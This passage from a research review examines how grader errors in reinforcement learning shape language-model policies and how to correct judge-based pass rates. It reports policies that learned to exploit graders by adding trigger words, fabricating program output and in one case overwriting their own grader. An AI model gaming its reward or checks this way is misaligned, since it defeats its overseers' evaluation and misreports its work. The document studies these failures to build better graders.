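| Grader during training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
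| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common typesetting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

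Systematic false negatives did little damage to accuracy because the policy learned to avoid them. Even a grader that rejected every answer in English only delayed learning. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo filled its answers with repeated words that confused the language detector. Both behaviours would annoy an English-speaking user, so false negatives can make a policy's behaviour worse without making its answers wrong. If the policy cannot avoid the rejections, for example because the grader fails every answer on some topic, it learns nothing about that topic.

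Systematic false positives were much more harmful. When the grader accepted near misses, almost every rollout passed by about step 50, so no rollout had an advantage over the others and learning stalled. When the word "Certainly" triggered the false positives, the policy put it at the start of mostly correct solutions and stalled in the same way. When "python" triggered them, the policy wrote a short program, made up its output and gave that as its answer.

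To explain why one word did so much more damage than the other, Egashira and colleagues measured the company each trigger keeps. If $S_t$ is the set of outputs that contain trigger $t$, its *conditional advantage* is

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

where $A^*(y)$ is the advantage output $y$ would get from a perfect grader. A negative value means that outputs with the trigger are worse than average. They then trained a separate policy for each of about 60 short phrases, with a grader that passed anything containing the phrase. Four of the results show the pattern:

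| Phrase that always passed | Share of outputs before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The two phrases that usually accompanied good work led to a plateau. Of the two that accompanied bad work, the common one destroyed the policy, which began repeating its instructions instead of answering. The rare one did almost no harm. Correct answers earned the same reward as answers with the phrase, so when the phrase was rare, correct answers probably spread first. Once nearly every rollout is correct, the phrase offers no further advantage. The result also fits Lyu, Zhao and Qin's finding, in the previous section, that a weakness is more dangerous if the policy already produces the outputs that trigger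 it.

The effect also depends on how consistently the grader makes the error. When "python" triggered a pass only 80% of the time, training was much slower but didn't fully collapse. At 50%, the policy ignored the trigger, because a correct answer earned twice as much reward on average. This is a reason to be cautious about majority votes, which make an error more consistent if the judge makes it in most gradings.

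The graders' initial error rates showed none of this. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of the grader that accepted near misses, so that it accepted only those that were too high or only those that were too low. It then made fewer errors at the start of training but produced worse policies, especially with OLMo. This is probably because it pushed the policy in one direction.

The outcome depended as much on what the policy tended to write as on the grader. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the fault that had ruined the other two models did not harm it.

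Using a perfect grader for one step in ten was enough to undo most of the plateaus, but preventing the collapse required using it for one step in two.

These faults are artificial and the task is simple, but the same pattern appeared with a 32-billion-parameter model and with two other training algorithms, so it isn't limited to one small model.

### A wrong answer key trains the wrong answer

A checker can compare answers perfectly and still make systematic errors if its key is wrong. On a task with a wrong key, every correct rollout fails, so the false-negative rate is 100%. If 30% of the wrong rollouts happen to match the key, the false-positive rate is 30% and $J$ is −0.3. The reasoning of Rad and colleagues implies that training on that task moves the model away from the correct answer and towards the one in the key.

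Zhu and Kang tested the extreme case, in which every answer in the key is wrong. An earlier study had trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on supposedly wrong answers that the model itself had generated, and reported almost the same accuracy as with the right ones. Zhu and Kang read 20 of these answers and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and the checker had failed to recognise other correct answers because they were in a different format. Zhu and Kang removed 16.4% of the key, which left 12,769 problems with answers they were confident were wrong.

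The model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, a standard test, after training on this corrected set than after training on right answers. It did no better than a model rewarded for putting any answer in a box. But the average reward on the wrong key was 149% higher, because the key contained mistakes the model already tended to make, so a developer watching only the reward would have preferred the wrong key.

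With smaller shares of wrong answers, the conflict with Plesner and colleagues largely disappears:

| Share of errors | Wrong answers in the key | Whole groups inverted at random |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1.5 points | −0.6 points |
| 50% | more than −3 points | −30.1 points |
| 100% | −9.8 points | – |

The models and tasks differ, so the columns aren't strictly comparable. But inverted groups should do more harm at 50%, because inverting half of all groups at random cancels out the signal on every task, while an answer key that is half wrong still gives a perfect signal on the other half.

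Zhu and Kang also trained with an answer key of random numbers, and accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. The policy must rarely have matched a random number, but when only one of 16 rollouts matches by chance, it gets a very large advantage. Training on these chance matches may explain the drop in accuracy.

Human labels can be wrong often enough to make trained models less accurate. Zhu and Kang took 600 questions from BIRD, a collection of plain-language questions with matching database queries. One researcher corrected the labels, and a second checked each correction. They changed 372 of the 600 labels and had only two disagreements to resolve. Five models trained on the original labels were 5% to 12% less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones. When half the answers in a mathematics answer key were wrong, the algorithms that other researchers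 have proposed for noisy rewards at best matched ordinary GRPO.

### What gaps in a real test suite did

Researchers planted most of these errors on purpose, but Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, used a test suite that developers already train on, with whatever gaps it had. Rajan's audit of test suites had left open whether such gaps harm a policy. Zhang tested this, fixing the hypotheses and main analyses in advance.

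Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 short Python tasks with two different graders. In one arm, a program earned a reward if it passed the task's original tests, about three per task. In the other, it had to pass a separate set of about 105 tests per task. Everything else was the same, and each arm had five runs of 400 steps. Zhang then tested both sets of policies on 292 other tasks, always with the larger set of tests.

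The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training, but the policies trained on them were only 0.20 points worse on the other tasks. The upper confidence bound on that gap was 0.75 points, half the limit of 1.5 that Zhang had set beforehand. That limit was generous, because training improved the policies by only about 2 points in total. A loss of 0.75 points would be about a third of that improvement.

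Zhang could also predict which tasks would have more false positives. Before training, Zhang had the model write 16 programs for each task, ran those that passed the original tests on the larger set, and measured what share failed. Tasks with a higher share of failures in this audit also tended to have a higher share of false positives during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On the 77 tasks that the audit flagged, 45.9% of rewarded rollouts were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other 173.

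The audit works less well on tasks the model rarely solves, because few of the 16 programs pass. It rated one task clean although only one program had passed, and more than half of that task's rewarded rollouts later turned out to be false positives.

Two other models gave similar results. The last column of the table is needed because the larger test set rejects some correct programs. Zhang checked every false positive against written rules to find which ones were really wrong.

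| Policy | Correlation between audit and training | False positives on flagged tasks, compared with the rest | Share of false positives that were really wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 0.80 | +43.8 points | 48% |
| deepseek-coder-1.3b | 0.81 | +45.6 points | 45% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.70 | +34.4 points | 63% |

If about half of the false positives were real errors, they did surprisingly little harm. In 11.9% of the groups where any program passed, all the passing programs were false positives, so those groups reinforced nothing else. Yet the share of false positives among rewarded rollouts barely changed, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last.

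The wrong programs don't seem to have shared anything a policy could learn. On the task with the largest persistent error, the 55 wrong programs were all different, and the untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake. Forgetting a special case in one task doesn't help with the next, whereas writing "python" worked on every problem. Gupta and Joshi cite the opposite extreme, a policy that could overwrite its own grader. It did so in 99.9% of rollouts, and its real pass rate fell to 1.2%.

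Zhang's result covers models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, short tasks and 400 training steps. In a follow-up, Zhang trained the two other models for 800 steps and again found no growth in false positives, although for Llama the test was too weak to rule out a moderate rise. Larger models on longer tasks may find gaps in the grader that they can exploit more than once.

It is also unclear whether the gaps harmed performance on similar tasks outside training. On held-out tasks with weak original tests, the Qwen policies trained on the larger test set scored 1.6 points higher, but deepseek-coder scored lower when trained on the larger set.

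### When judges disagree about a rollout

When two judges give a rollout different scores, at least one is wrong, and the developer has to decide what reward to use. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu and colleagues compared five judges and then trained policies on pairs of judges. They tried averaging the two scores, giving more weight to the more confident judge, and dropping a rollout from training when the ratings differed by more than 30% of the scale.

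| Judges | Method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Alone | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Alone | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Alone | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | Average | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | Average, disputed rollouts dropped | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | Average, disputed rollouts dropped | 0.295 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | Weighted by certainty | 0.330 |
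| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | Weighted by certainty, disputed rollouts dropped | 0.364 |

Averaging Gemini's and DeepSeek's ratings produced a policy between the two, closer to the worse one. Averaging reduces errors that differ at random between judges, but many of these disagreements were in the same direction. In later runs with GPT-4o-mini and a newer DeepSeek model, GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating in 99.6% of the disputed rollouts.

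One of these rollouts answered a question about whether a child's refusal to donate bone marrow could be overridden. The rubric required the answer to say clearly that the refusal should not be overridden, but the answer argued that overriding it could be justified. GPT-4o-mini rated the answer 4.99 out of 5 and DeepSeek rated it 1.96. Averaging the two ratings would have given a direct violation of the rubric about 3.5, the score of a fairly good answer.

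To drop a rollout, Liu and colleagues replaced its reward with the mean of the undisputed rollouts in its group, which gives it an advantage of zero. In the group of eight described earlier, suppose one of two judges wrongly accepts a fourth rollout. Averaging the judges' scores gives that rollout an advantage of +0.13, and dropping it gives 0. But dropping also discards the warning when one judge detects a real problem that the other misses.

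The evidence that dropping disputed rollouts helps is mixed. Dropping them raised the score for Gemini and DeepSeek from 0.307 to 0.347, but with a plain average of DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, the policy scored 0.295, worse than with either judge alone. The results also depended heavily on the cut-off. On a sample of 1,000 prompts, the Gemini and DeepSeek policy scored 0.314 with nothing dropped, 0.301 with a cut-off of 25%, 0.330 at 30% and 0.273 at 35%. If disputed rollouts were the problem, nearby cut-offs should have helped too. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the confidence intervals for HealthBench don't cover variation between training runs.

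GPT-4o-mini also marked the HealthBench answers. When GLM-5.3-Flash marked them instead, the average without disputed rollouts scored 0.322, below the 0.332 for DeepSeek alone. The combination of weighting and dropping disputed rollouts still came first, at 0.355. On GPQA Diamond, a science test, that combination scored 0.412 and the best single judge scored 0.406, a difference that was not statistically significant.

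### Which harm each test can warn of

| Test | What the tester finds | Likely harm in training |
|---|---|---|
| Regrading the same output | Verdicts that change at random | Slower learning and a worse policy on a fixed budget |
| Agreement between raters | Labels that other qualified people dispute | Training towards a wrong answer or one rater's reading |
| Edge cases | A kind of wrong output that passes nearly every time | A plateau or collapse, if the policy can produce it |

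*Regrading* gives a rough estimate of the delay. If a judge's usual verdict is right but the judge departs from it 13.6% of the time (the average flip rate Yagubyan measured), both error rates are 13.6% and $J$ is 0.73. Under Rad and colleagues' rule, training would then take about 1.4 times as many steps. The actual delay could be longer, because flips concentrate on borderline outputs, and training the policy depends on a good grader telling those outputs apart.

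*Agreement between raters* matters most where a single person wrote the label or key. A second reader can find many errors, as the BIRD labels show. Where raters disagree because the rubric is unclear, as with the missing citation in the Thai bar examination, the policy will learn whichever interpretation the grader applies.

*Edge cases* can reveal the most damaging errors, but the tester should also measure how often the policy produces each case and whether it usually appears in good or bad work. Zhang's audit needed only a stricter set of tests and 16 outputs per task from the untrained policy. The grader that accepted "python" would have passed a regrading test perfectly, and it made no errors on outputs without that word.

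## Does a grader that does better on tests train a better model?

Testing a grader is more useful if the results help predict how good the trained policy will be. To check this, researchers train copies of the same policy, each with a different grader whose test results they know, then compare the trained policies on a separate test. The experiments so far suggest that clearly weak graders produce worse policies, but that test results predict policy quality much less reliably among reasonably good graders.

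### Weak graders train worse policies

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, measured how well five LLM judges agreed with experts on 940 rubric items. They then used each judge to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical rubrics. Early in training, the policy saw some of the rubric items in its prompt, and the researchers gradually removed them. GPT-4.1 scored the trained policies on 500 held-out HealthBench conversations and on LLMEval-Med, another medical test.

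| Training judge | Kappa with experts | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 23.4 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.58 | 45.3 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.74 | 48.9 | 60.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.74 | 56.6 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.76 | 56.4 | 65.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.80 | 56.6 | 65.8 |

The correlation between kappa and the HealthBench score is 0.84, but it falls to 0.48 without the weakest judge. Policies trained with two judges that both had a kappa of 0.74 scored 7.7 points apart, while raising kappa from 0.76 to 0.80 added only 0.2 points. With 940 verdicts, each kappa is uncertain by about ±0.04, so the test can't reliably distinguish 0.74 from 0.76.

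Using Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge instead of Qwen3-32B cut the grading time per step from 60 seconds to 18. The policy trained with it gained 25.5 points rather than 33, a drop of nearly a quarter, though Zhou and colleagues call the loss in quality slight. Some of that gap could be chance, because they don't report how much policies trained with the same judge vary.

*VerifyBench* covers graders that compare an answer with a reference. It has 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one wrong answer, so a grader's J is twice its accuracy minus one. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VerifyBench*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems with five graders:

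| Grader | Accuracy on VerifyBench | J |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61.0% | 0.22 |
| math-verify | 67.0% | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1% | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% | 0.84 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.8% | 0.90 |

The two most accurate graders led to significant gains on mathematics tests. Yan and colleagues warn that weaker graders may even make a policy worse. None of the five graders scored between 81.1% and 92.0%, so the experiment can't show how accurate a grader has to be. All five had a positive J, so under Rad and colleagues' model, random errors at these rates would only have slowed learning. If a policy did get worse, a likely cause is systematic errors, which overall accuracy doesn't reveal.

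The more accurate grader also led to a better model without reinforcement learning. Yan and colleagues had graders select solutions written by one model, then trained another model to imitate the selected solutions. Training on gpt-oss-20b's selections produced a better model than training on those of Llama-3.1-8B, which was 73.1% accurate on VerifyBench. The model in training could not exploit the grader, because the solutions were already written.

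*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides a third comparison, between two small judges. One is an 8-billion-parameter model that writes its verdicts, and the other is a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the internal activations of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. On a test with science questions, the larger judge had a macro-F1 of 0.609 and the probe had 0.835.

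Training with the probe also produced the better policy, as the test would predict. The policy's rubric score rose from 0.232 to 0.643 with the probe and to 0.594 with the larger judge, which took 10.7 times as long to grade. But the improvement with the larger judge was 88% of that with the probe, so the gap between them was much smaller than the test scores would suggest.

Accuracy may not explain all of that gap. The larger judge gave each item a yes or no, while the probe gave a probability, which can separate rollouts that would otherwise get the same reward. GPT-4o also labeled both the probe's training data and the test data, so the probe's test score measures agreement with GPT-4o, not with people.

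### An average hides which errors a grader makes

Suppose half of all answers meet a rubric item, and two judges each get 13% of their verdicts wrong, so both have a kappa of 0.74. If one judge's mistakes are scattered and the other's are all on answers that claim to meet the item but don't, a policy can exploit only the second judge.

Accuracy can be even more misleading when most of the test answers are wrong. In one set of mathematics questions in *xVerify*, only about a fifth of the answers were correct, so a checker that rejected everything would have had an accuracy of about 79%. The last two columns below follow from the accuracy and F1 scores that *xVerify* reports. F1 gives no credit for correct rejections.

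| Grader | Accuracy | Correct answers accepted (estimate) | J (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker from DeepSeekMath | 79.8% | 6–7% | 0.05 |
| math-verify | 87.7% | 51–55% | 0.5 |
| xVerify, 14 billion parameters | 95.7% | 91–98% | 0.9 |

The DeepSeekMath checker was only 16 percentage points less accurate than xVerify, but its verdicts carried almost no signal.

Even so, correcting many of a grader's errors may improve the policy only a little. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that found 38.5% of 226,000 answers rejected by a rule-based checker were correct. Repairing such errors raised the trained policy's score only from 51.8 to 54.5. Policies can often learn to write answers in a form the checker accepts, as Egashira and colleagues' policies did.

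A grader can also do well on tests and then fail in training. Gupta and Joshi describe a reward model for reasoning steps that had resisted gradient-based attacks, yet a policy exploited it during training. In another study they cite, five of ten training runs collapsed on mathematics problems. All ten runs used the same judge, so no test of the judge alone could have predicted which five would fail.

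### Test the grader on the policy's own rollouts

Two tests can rank the same graders in opposite orders. One general-purpose reward model scored 93.3% on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models prefer the better of two answers. It scored 63.5% on VerifyBench when Yan and colleagues had it choose between the correct and the wrong answer to each question without seeing the reference answer. A more specialised reward model scored lower on RewardBench, at 82.1%, but higher on VerifyBench, at 78.0%.

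Xie and colleagues also tested both judges on general prompts, where the larger judge scored slightly higher than the probe, 0.888 to 0.875. Only the test with science questions, which resembled the training task, predicted which judge would train the better policy.

An overall score can also include kinds of output that the policy will never produce. For example, math-verify's overall score of 67.0% combines 85.6% on numerical answers with 51.6% on free text, which is close to guessing. The overall score is therefore too low for a policy that only answers with numbers.

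Difficult cases can also distort the comparison. On VerifyBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 answers on which judges disagreed, math-verify scored 76.0% and Qwen3-4B 72.4%, the reverse of their order on the main test. But 709 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, so a checker that rejected every answer would score 70.9%. A checker that tends to reject answers has an advantage on this set that it wouldn't have in training.

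The test should also give the grader the same information it gets in training. Without the reference answer, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on VerifyBench fell from 92.0% to 74.4%.

Even with the right task and instructions, answers from many different models are easier to tell apart than one policy's rollouts. Suppose a judge's scores for the same answer vary with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, as in Yagubyan's experiment, and that quality and errors are normally distributed. If the quality of the test answers has a standard deviation of 2 points, the judge's reliability is

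$$\frac{2^2}{2^2 + 0.6^2} = 0.92$$

and it gives the better of two answers the higher score about 91% of the time. If the quality of one policy's rollouts has a standard deviation of only 0.3 points, the reliability is

$$\frac{0.3^2}{0.3^2 + 0.6^2} = 0.20$$

and the judge picks the better rollout about 65% of the time. GRPO then scales these mostly random differences up to full-sized advantages. A developer should therefore generate groups of rollouts from the policy and check whether the grader ranks them correctly within each group.

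### Scores that treat different rollouts alike

A grader can also judge every item correctly but give different rollouts the same reward. On the bicarbonate rubric, an answer that meets items 1 and 4 earns 8 of the 20 points, and so does one that meets items 2 and 5. Only the second answer recommends the safe dose, but training would favour neither.

Small differences in reward can also be a problem. Gupta and Joshi note that one variant of GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With that variant, a grader that always gives correct answers 0.52 and wrong ones 0.50 ranks every pair correctly, but the rewards differ by only 0.02. A pass/fail grader that makes random errors on 10% of both correct and wrong answers produces an average difference of 0.8, 40 times as large. At the same learning rate, the less accurate grader would train the policy much faster.

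Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, tried to separate rollouts that earn the same number of points. They borrowed a method from educational testing, which estimates a student's ability from which questions the student got right, not just how many. In their model, the probability that rollout $i$ meets rubric item $j$ is

$$P_{ij} = \Phi\big(a_j\,(z_i - b_j)\big)$$

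where $z_i$ is the rollout's quality, $b_j$ is the item's difficulty, and $a_j$ is how sharply the item separates good rollouts from bad ones. $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A small network predicts $a_j$ and $b_j$ from the text of the prompt and the item. The reward is the value of $z_i$ that best fits all the verdicts, given a prior assumption that most rollouts are near average.

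Among pairs of rollouts that met the same number of rubric items, a simplified version of this method separated 83.3% in medicine and 39.3% in science. Averaged over four datasets, policies trained with the full method met 1.7 percentage points more rubric items than policies trained on summed points. GPT-5.5 supplied the verdicts for both methods, so a more accurate judge can't explain the gain. The gain could still be due to chance, because each method had only one training run.

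The method assumes that a single underlying quality makes a rollout more likely to meet each item. This assumption may not hold for the bicarbonate question, where an answer can show all the arithmetic and still recommend a dangerous dose.

Yazdani and colleagues also suggest a more direct way to compare graders. They left 21% of the rubric items unjudged and found that the resulting advantages still correlated at 0.95 with those from the full rubric. A developer could calculate the same correlation between advantages from a judge's verdicts and those from experts' verdicts. This would measure errors in the quantity that GRPO trains on, including errors from combining the items.

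### How well does repeatability predict the result?

None of these experiments varied a judge's repeatability while keeping its usual verdicts the same. The nearest evidence comes from experiments that flip rewards at random. In one that Gupta and Joshi cite, the flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, with large differences between models. Restoring clipping, a standard limit on how far each update can move the policy, raised the score under noisy rewards by about 6 points. The flip rate alone therefore can't predict how far a policy's score will fall.

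Artificial flips also affect obvious and borderline outputs equally, whereas an LLM judge's flips occur mostly on close calls. A better experiment would train one set of policies on single verdicts and another on majority votes from the same judge. If the two sets performed equally well, the judge's flips would matter little for that task.

### The final test matters too

How researchers measure the trained policy also affects whether a grader seems to predict training results. Zhou and colleagues damaged their medical rubrics in several ways and trained a new policy on each version, this time without showing the policy any rubric items. They then tested the policies on HealthBench and on MedQA, a multiple-choice medical exam with an answer key.

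| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench | MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 23.4 | 61.8 |
| Original | 52.0 | 62.3 |
| Contradictory items added | 46.8 | 62.0 |
| Vague or subjective items added | 43.7 | 62.1 |
| Half the items removed | 43.2 | 61.9 |
| Points reversed, so that good answers lose points | 4.3 | 61.2 |

On HealthBench, adding vague items lowered the policy's score by 8.3 points, almost as much as removing half the rubric did. This is a good reason to find and rewrite the items on which raters disagree. On MedQA, even the policy trained to give bad answers scored only 1.1 points below the one trained on the original rubrics. MedQA is scored without an LLM judge, but it mostly tests knowledge that this training hardly changed, so it can't show which rubrics were better.

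HealthBench does show the difference, but its test rubrics come from the same collection as the training rubrics, so it can't reveal harm from anything that both sets leave out.

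## How do these tests differ from task-completion rates?

A task-completion rate is the share of tasks that the grader marks as done. Developers can calculate it from the grades that training already produces. It measures the policy only if the grader is right, and the tests in the earlier sections check whether it is.

| | Task-completion rate | Tests of the grader |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | The policy | The grader |
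| What varies | The policy's outputs, from one checkpoint to the next | The gradings, the raters or the kinds of output |
| What stays fixed | The tasks and the grader | The outputs under test |
| What counts as the truth | The grader's verdict | Another grading, other raters' labels or a verdict known in advance |

Developers can use completion rates to set the difficulty of tasks, which no grader test can do. Several people whom Barber and Denain interviewed want the policy to solve a new task at least 2% to 3% of the time, and one suggested discarding a task once the rate reaches about 70%. Discarding these easier tasks lowers the average completion rate even though the policy has not become worse.

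### One rise, two possible causes

Let $c$ be the share of outputs that are really correct. Averaging the expected reward from the section on training over all outputs gives the pass rate that the developer sees, $q$:

$$q = f_+ + J\,c$$

As before, $f_+$ and $f_-$ are the false-positive and false-negative rates. The table starts with a policy that is right 40% of the time and shows two ways its observed pass rate could rise from 38% to 52%.

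| | Before training | The policy improves | False positives spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| False-negative rate | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| True success rate | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| **Observed pass rate** | **38%** | **52%** | **52%** |
| Passing outputs that are wrong | 16% | 8% | 38% |

In the last column, the policy has learned to produce more of the wrong outputs that the grader accepts. The pass rate alone can't distinguish this from real progress, but a person who read 50 passing outputs from each policy would expect to find about 19 wrong ones from this policy and 4 from the other.

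Even with constant error rates, a true rise of 20 points produces an observed rise of only 14, because the equation multiplies every true change by $J$. The observed rate is too high when the true rate is below $f_+/(f_+ + f_-)$, which is one third here, and too low when the true rate is above that.

### Correcting a pass rate

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of positive results is a bad estimate and gave the correction, which solves the equation above for the true rate:

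$$c = \frac{q - f_+}{J}$$

An observed rate of 52% becomes (0.52 − 0.10) / 0.70, or 60%.

The correction needs good estimates of both error rates. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, apply it to a survey in which 5.3% of pregnant participants tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The corrected figure is 2.4%, but its standard error is 3.7 points, mainly because the estimate of the test's false-positive rate came from only 32 uninfected people. They also note that the formula sometimes gives a rate below 0% or above 100%, which can mean that the error rates don't fit the new data.

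Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, applied the method to LLM judges and added confidence intervals that account for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. Suppose a judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and 90% of correct ones, and passes 30% of a very large set of answers. A developer would need about 200 human labels to get a confidence interval narrower than 10 percentage points.

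With that many labels, the developer might get a more precise estimate by ignoring the judge. If people label 200 random outputs and 60% are correct, the margin of error is about ±6.8 points. If the developer instead uses those labels to correct the pass rate of the judge in the table above, the margin is about ±7.2 points, even if the judge grades an unlimited number of outputs. When a judge's two error rates are equal, the formulas of Lee, Zeng and colleagues imply that correcting its pass rate is more precise than using the labels alone only if $J$ is above about 0.71. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark.

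### Why the correction fails when error rates drift

The correction still works if the policy's accuracy changes, as long as $f_+$ and $f_-$ stay the same, but training can change those rates too. If a developer corrects the last column of the table with the original error rates, the result is 60% again, although the true rate is still 40%. The uncorrected figures show a false rise of 14 points, and the corrected ones show a false rise of 20.

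In general, if the old policy's true success rate is known, the error in the corrected change is

$$\frac{(1-c)\,\Delta f_+ - c\,\Delta f_-}{J_{\text{old}}}$$

where $\Delta$ marks the change in each error rate and $c$ is the new policy's true success rate. A low $J$ therefore makes the damage worse.

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) tested three LLM judges on code changes that 35 published AI agents made for 250 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The judges did not see the test results, which served as the ground truth. Across 20 pairs of successive agent versions, the judges' estimates of the change in success rate were off by an average of 3.8 percentage points. Correcting the judges' pass rate for the new version with their error rates on the old version raised the average error to 19.5 points. The correction increased the error in 59 of the 60 combinations of judge and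 version pair.

Some of that increase would have happened without drift, because dividing by a small $J$ also magnifies sampling errors. The correction multiplied the average error by about 1.7 in simulations where the judge treated every agent alike, and by 5.2 with the real judges.

On the same tasks, the judges accepted failed attempts 21 to 26 percentage points more often when the attempts came from the more capable half of the agents. The agents mostly ran on different models, so the study doesn't show how fast error rates change within one training run. The direction of the effect does match what Zhou, Xu and colleagues found for mathematics solutions.

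Drift can reverse a comparison. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models widened the gap to 33.0 points, with a confidence interval that excluded any lead for Gemma. The judge's $J$ was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's.

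Fiedler recommends measuring $J$ separately for each model and reporting the difference. But a small difference doesn't guarantee a good correction. On mathematics questions, the difference in $J$ could have been due to chance, yet the correction turned a true lead of 0.3 points for Gemma into a deficit of 8.9 points.

Researchers sometimes have to assume that error rates measured on one set of data apply to another. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points. The researchers estimated its error rates from 164 labelled pairs and used them to correct its results on 65,704 pairs. None of the labelled pairs consisted of two human comments, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not test whether the error rates apply to such pairs.

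### Steady totals from unsteady verdicts

Random errors partly cancel out in a pass rate. Suppose the grader from the first column of the table grades 1,000 outputs, 400 of them correct, and makes each error independently. If a developer runs the grader again on the same outputs, about 236 verdicts will change, but the pass rate will typically move by only one or two points, because most changes from pass to fail offset changes from fail to pass.

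This is why the top five models stayed the same in all ten of Ayyagari's runs with Gemini as the judge. With the less repeatable Claude Sonnet judges, however, the top three or top five changed in about half of the comparisons between runs.

A total can also be roughly right even when individual verdicts often differ from people's. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges compare answers from nine AI systems in 4,000 Chatbot Arena contests, each with one human vote.

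| Judge | Same verdict three times | Kappa with human votes | Kendall's tau with human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94% | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87% | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 81% | 0.05 | 0.17 |

Flash-Lite and Haiku had a low kappa, but they ranked 34 of the 36 pairs of systems in the same order as the human votes did. Individual voters are inconsistent too, so kappa probably understates how good these judges are. On 22 of the 23 pairs where people had a fairly clear preference, 25 verdicts from either judge were enough to identify the preferred system. On eight of those pairs, it took at least 50 human votes to do the same.

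On 16 of the 23 pairs, GPT-6 Luna failed to identify the preferred system reliably at any sample size Han and Kim tried. More verdicts would not have helped, because it strongly favoured Anthropic's systems compared with human voters, and averaging does not remove that bias.

### Rewards for single rollouts

A ranking compares averages over hundreds of outputs, whereas GRPO compares a few rollouts of the same task. A grader's ability to tell harder tasks from easier ones therefore doesn't help in training.

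Much of a judge's apparent skill can come from tracking differences between prompts rather than between answers to the same prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 across all answers, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. About three quarters of the variation in its scores was between prompts.

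When Landesberg then used the judge to choose the best answer to each prompt, its choices achieved only 21% of the improvement over random selection that perfect choices would have brought. Ties were a large part of the problem, because the judge used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs. In a separate test on pairs, having the judge compare the two answers directly instead of scoring each one separately raised its share of the possible improvement from 21% to 61%.

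Landesberg accepts that the overall correlation can still be suitable for comparing models across many prompts. The study tested how well a judge selects among finished answers, mostly from different models or under different instructions, so it provides only indirect evidence of how that judge would affect training.

Systematic grading errors also matter more in training than in ranking, because a policy can learn to trigger them, while the systems being ranked don't change.

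### Are grader metrics harder to improve?

Invisible Technologies claims that metrics of grader quality are harder to optimise than metrics of task completion. The company offers no data, but the claim is plausible if "task completion" means the rate measured with the training grader.

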